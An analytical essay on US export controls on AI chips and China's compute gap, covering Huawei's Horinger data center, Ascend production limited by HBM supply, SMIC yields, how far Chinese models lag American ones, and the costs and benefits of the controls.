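Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling units could remove, which limits how much power the servers can use. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. In some images, the fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were turning and the buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei was selling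 about four months before each building opened, and concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The Horinger data center has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. The largest site on Epoch AI's list in August 2024 had about 80,000, so Horinger is roughly two years behind.

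Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for its computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the servers' power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is more of an expense than a limit.

Comparing two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, and the largest clusters that Chinese companies use may be outside China. By one rough estimate, a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia was due to reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s in 2026. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the cluster would have nearly eight times Horinger's capacity.

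Estimates for whole countries are less certain. In a March 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent, but such datasets miss systems that their owners keep secret. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares computing capacity in the United States with the capacity Chinese companies can use anywhere in the world. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets American cloud companies rent chips to Chinese customers, Rhodium expects the ratio to peak at 7 to 1 in 2027. If Washington strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses, the ratio that year would be 12 to 1. Assuming American capacity is the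 same in both cases, the stricter policy would leave Chinese companies with about 40 percent less computing power. Rented chips have supplied up to a quarter of the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026).

Another method starts from how much people use AI. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis takes figures from OpenAI, which had about 200 business customers using over a trillion tokens a year and 9,000 using over 10 billion. It assumes that one H100-equivalent can process 800,000 tokens an hour:

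(200 × 10¹² + 9,000 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (8,760 hours × 800,000) ≈ 41,000 H100-equivalents

The analysis uses this American figure to estimate that Chinese businesses need about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and that this is 21 percent of what China uses to run models, which would make the total about 240,000. But Cottier and Bye's sales figures imply that Huawei had sold 910Cs equivalent to almost 700,000 H100s by March 2026. Training and idle chips could each account for some of the difference. The usage estimate is also uncertain, because halving the assumed speed would double the estimate.

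### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's 2025 figure is four times the maximum that Kessler gave Congress that June. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis found that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and that Huawei was also using Samsung memory.

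Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were all H200s and had all arrived, they would have matched Huawei's production for the year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than anything else at the moment. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

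| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Because of this stockpile, the rule would have looked like a failure if judged by Huawei's 2025 output. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

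Epoch AI also breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, and for 2028 it is about 11 × 9, or roughly 100. The first factor falls because CXMT is expanding quickly, which eases the memory shortage, and the second rises because Nvidia's chips pull further ahead. The controls on chipmaking machines therefore matter more over time, because they keep SMIC from making denser chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

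SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is mostly a matter of leaks. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that it was close to 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei has since reduced the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably to improve the yield. If defects fall randomly across a wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

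At a defect rate where 40 percent of the larger dies work, 58 percent of the smaller ones would work. Huawei would therefore get over 40 percent more usable silicon from each wafer by using the smaller dies, without any improvement in SMIC's manufacturing.

Better Chinese machines could change this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030. The Chinese immersion machines reported in July 2026 could arrive sooner. They would help SMIC make more chips, though probably not denser ones.

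A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to reduce the supply of chips because factories keep using the machines they already have. Epoch AI assumes that, even after a machine is running, it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip and four more for the chip to reach a working data center. The equipment that Chinese companies rushed to buy in 2023 and 2024 is still adding to output, and a ban passed in December 2026 might have little visible effect before 2028.

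### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) are Chinese, so analysts often use their lag behind closed models as a stand-in for China's lag behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, although export controls do not restrict Amazon's chip purchases.

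Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's own index has shown an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on the questions. Wang puts the American labs' lead at six to nine months.

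A lag of this size is about what a large shortage of chips should produce. Suppose developers in both countries know the same methods, but the Chinese have a seventh of the computing power. Suppose also that the leading labs use four times as much computing each year, and that better methods make it three times as productive, so that effective computing power grows twelvefold. Both rates are close to common estimates. Then

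lag = ln 7 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years

or a little over nine months. Doubling the gap in computing power would add only about three months. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed. Chinese labs can also shorten it by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

Chinese developers often say they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to a smaller amount of training. Moonshot's staff told Reddit users in November 2025 that they trained on H800s and that American labs had better chips and more of them. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations in January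 2026, when the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years below 20 percent. A lab that is behind has a reason to blame its chips, but these companies also had a reason not to admit weakness, because they had investors and customers to impress.

Benchmarks also don't measure how widely a lab can deploy its models. A lab with few chips may train one excellent model and then struggle to serve everyone who wants to use it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having far more computing power to use AI across its economy. But Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models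 spread.

### What American companies have lost

Nvidia's lost sales are easiest to measure for the H20, because the company already had the chips and the customers when the government stopped the sales in April 2025. Nvidia said it lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Its revenue in the next quarter was $46.7 billion, so another $8 billion in sales would have raised it by about 17 percent. The loss is harder to estimate for chips that Nvidia never made for China, since it could use the same manufacturing capacity for other customers.

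Toolmakers' early warnings proved too pessimistic. In October 2022 Lam said the new rules would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Toolmakers' sales to China then rose sharply, partly because factories there stocked up before further rules. Lam might have sold even more without the controls, but the controls also prompted some of the buying, so it is uncertain whether they raised or lowered sales in those years.

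*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, tries to isolate the cost to American suppliers. It identifies companies that were supplying Chinese customers when the US government restricted those customers, and compares them with similar companies that were not. The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not restricted, and the paper found no sign that new customers in the United States or friendly countries made up for the lost ones.

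The comparison with similar companies makes this better evidence than a chief executive's forecast. But a fall in share prices reflects the losses investors expected, which can include losses from feared retaliation. The paper also mostly covers restrictions on named companies before the AI boom. Its results probably apply better to toolmakers than to Nvidia.

### Why Chinese buyers switched

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero by October 2025, according to Jensen Huang. But China wanted its own chips long before the controls. It started a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a goal of getting 70 percent of its core components and materials from domestic suppliers within a decade. It started a second fund in 2019 and a third in 2024. The third was about as large as the first two combined, so the controls may have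 increased the spending.

The timing of sales helps to separate the effects of American and Chinese policy. From 2022 to early 2025, Chinese companies bought the best Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, even when Huawei had an alternative. Epoch AI expected them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In this period, American limits were the main reason to buy Huawei's chips.

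The United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, but Chinese purchases did not recover because Beijing discouraged them. Beijing later held back most of the H200s too. Since the summer of 2025, its policy has been a more immediate cause of the switch away from Nvidia than the American controls. The effects of the two policies are hard to separate completely, because the American bans gave Beijing a good reason not to depend on Nvidia.

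Chinese companies are getting more use out of Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors.

### The strongest case on each side

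People who think the controls work cite figures for chips, and their best evidence is Huawei's own history. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 with a speed of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about twice that of Nvidia's best chip at the time and not far below that of the 2020 A100. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, and SMIC could not buy EUV machines. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's chips about four years behind Nvidia's. In his June 2026 testimony, David Feith gave American and allied controls much of the credit for the widening gap. Nvidia's own progress must account for some of it, but Huawei's fall from near parity is hard to explain without the loss of TSMC. That evidence supports the controls on foundries and machines much more than the ban on selling finished chips.

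Supporters of that ban point to how much computing power exports could add in China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's production estimates are consistent with that. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese labs could use such chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost. It also thinks the sales would do little to slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

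Critics point out that after four years of controls, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones, and Chinese companies have obtained a large share of their computing power by renting or smuggling chips. Meanwhile, American companies have lost sales, and Huawei has gained customers it might not otherwise have had. The renting and smuggling are strong evidence against the controls as Washington has enforced them, but they don't show whether stricter enforcement would work, and supporters can cite them as a reason to close the gaps.

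The critics' best argument is about the next few years. Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 give the American advantage in computing power under each policy:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement produces a larger gap in either column. But if strict enforcement caused China's production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, and the United States would have given up the sales for a lead that lasted only a few years. Beijing's refusal of chips it could have bought suggests that it is already pushing hard for self-sufficiency, which makes such a large response less likely. Nobody has yet measured how much faster Chinese chipmakers improve when the controls tighten.
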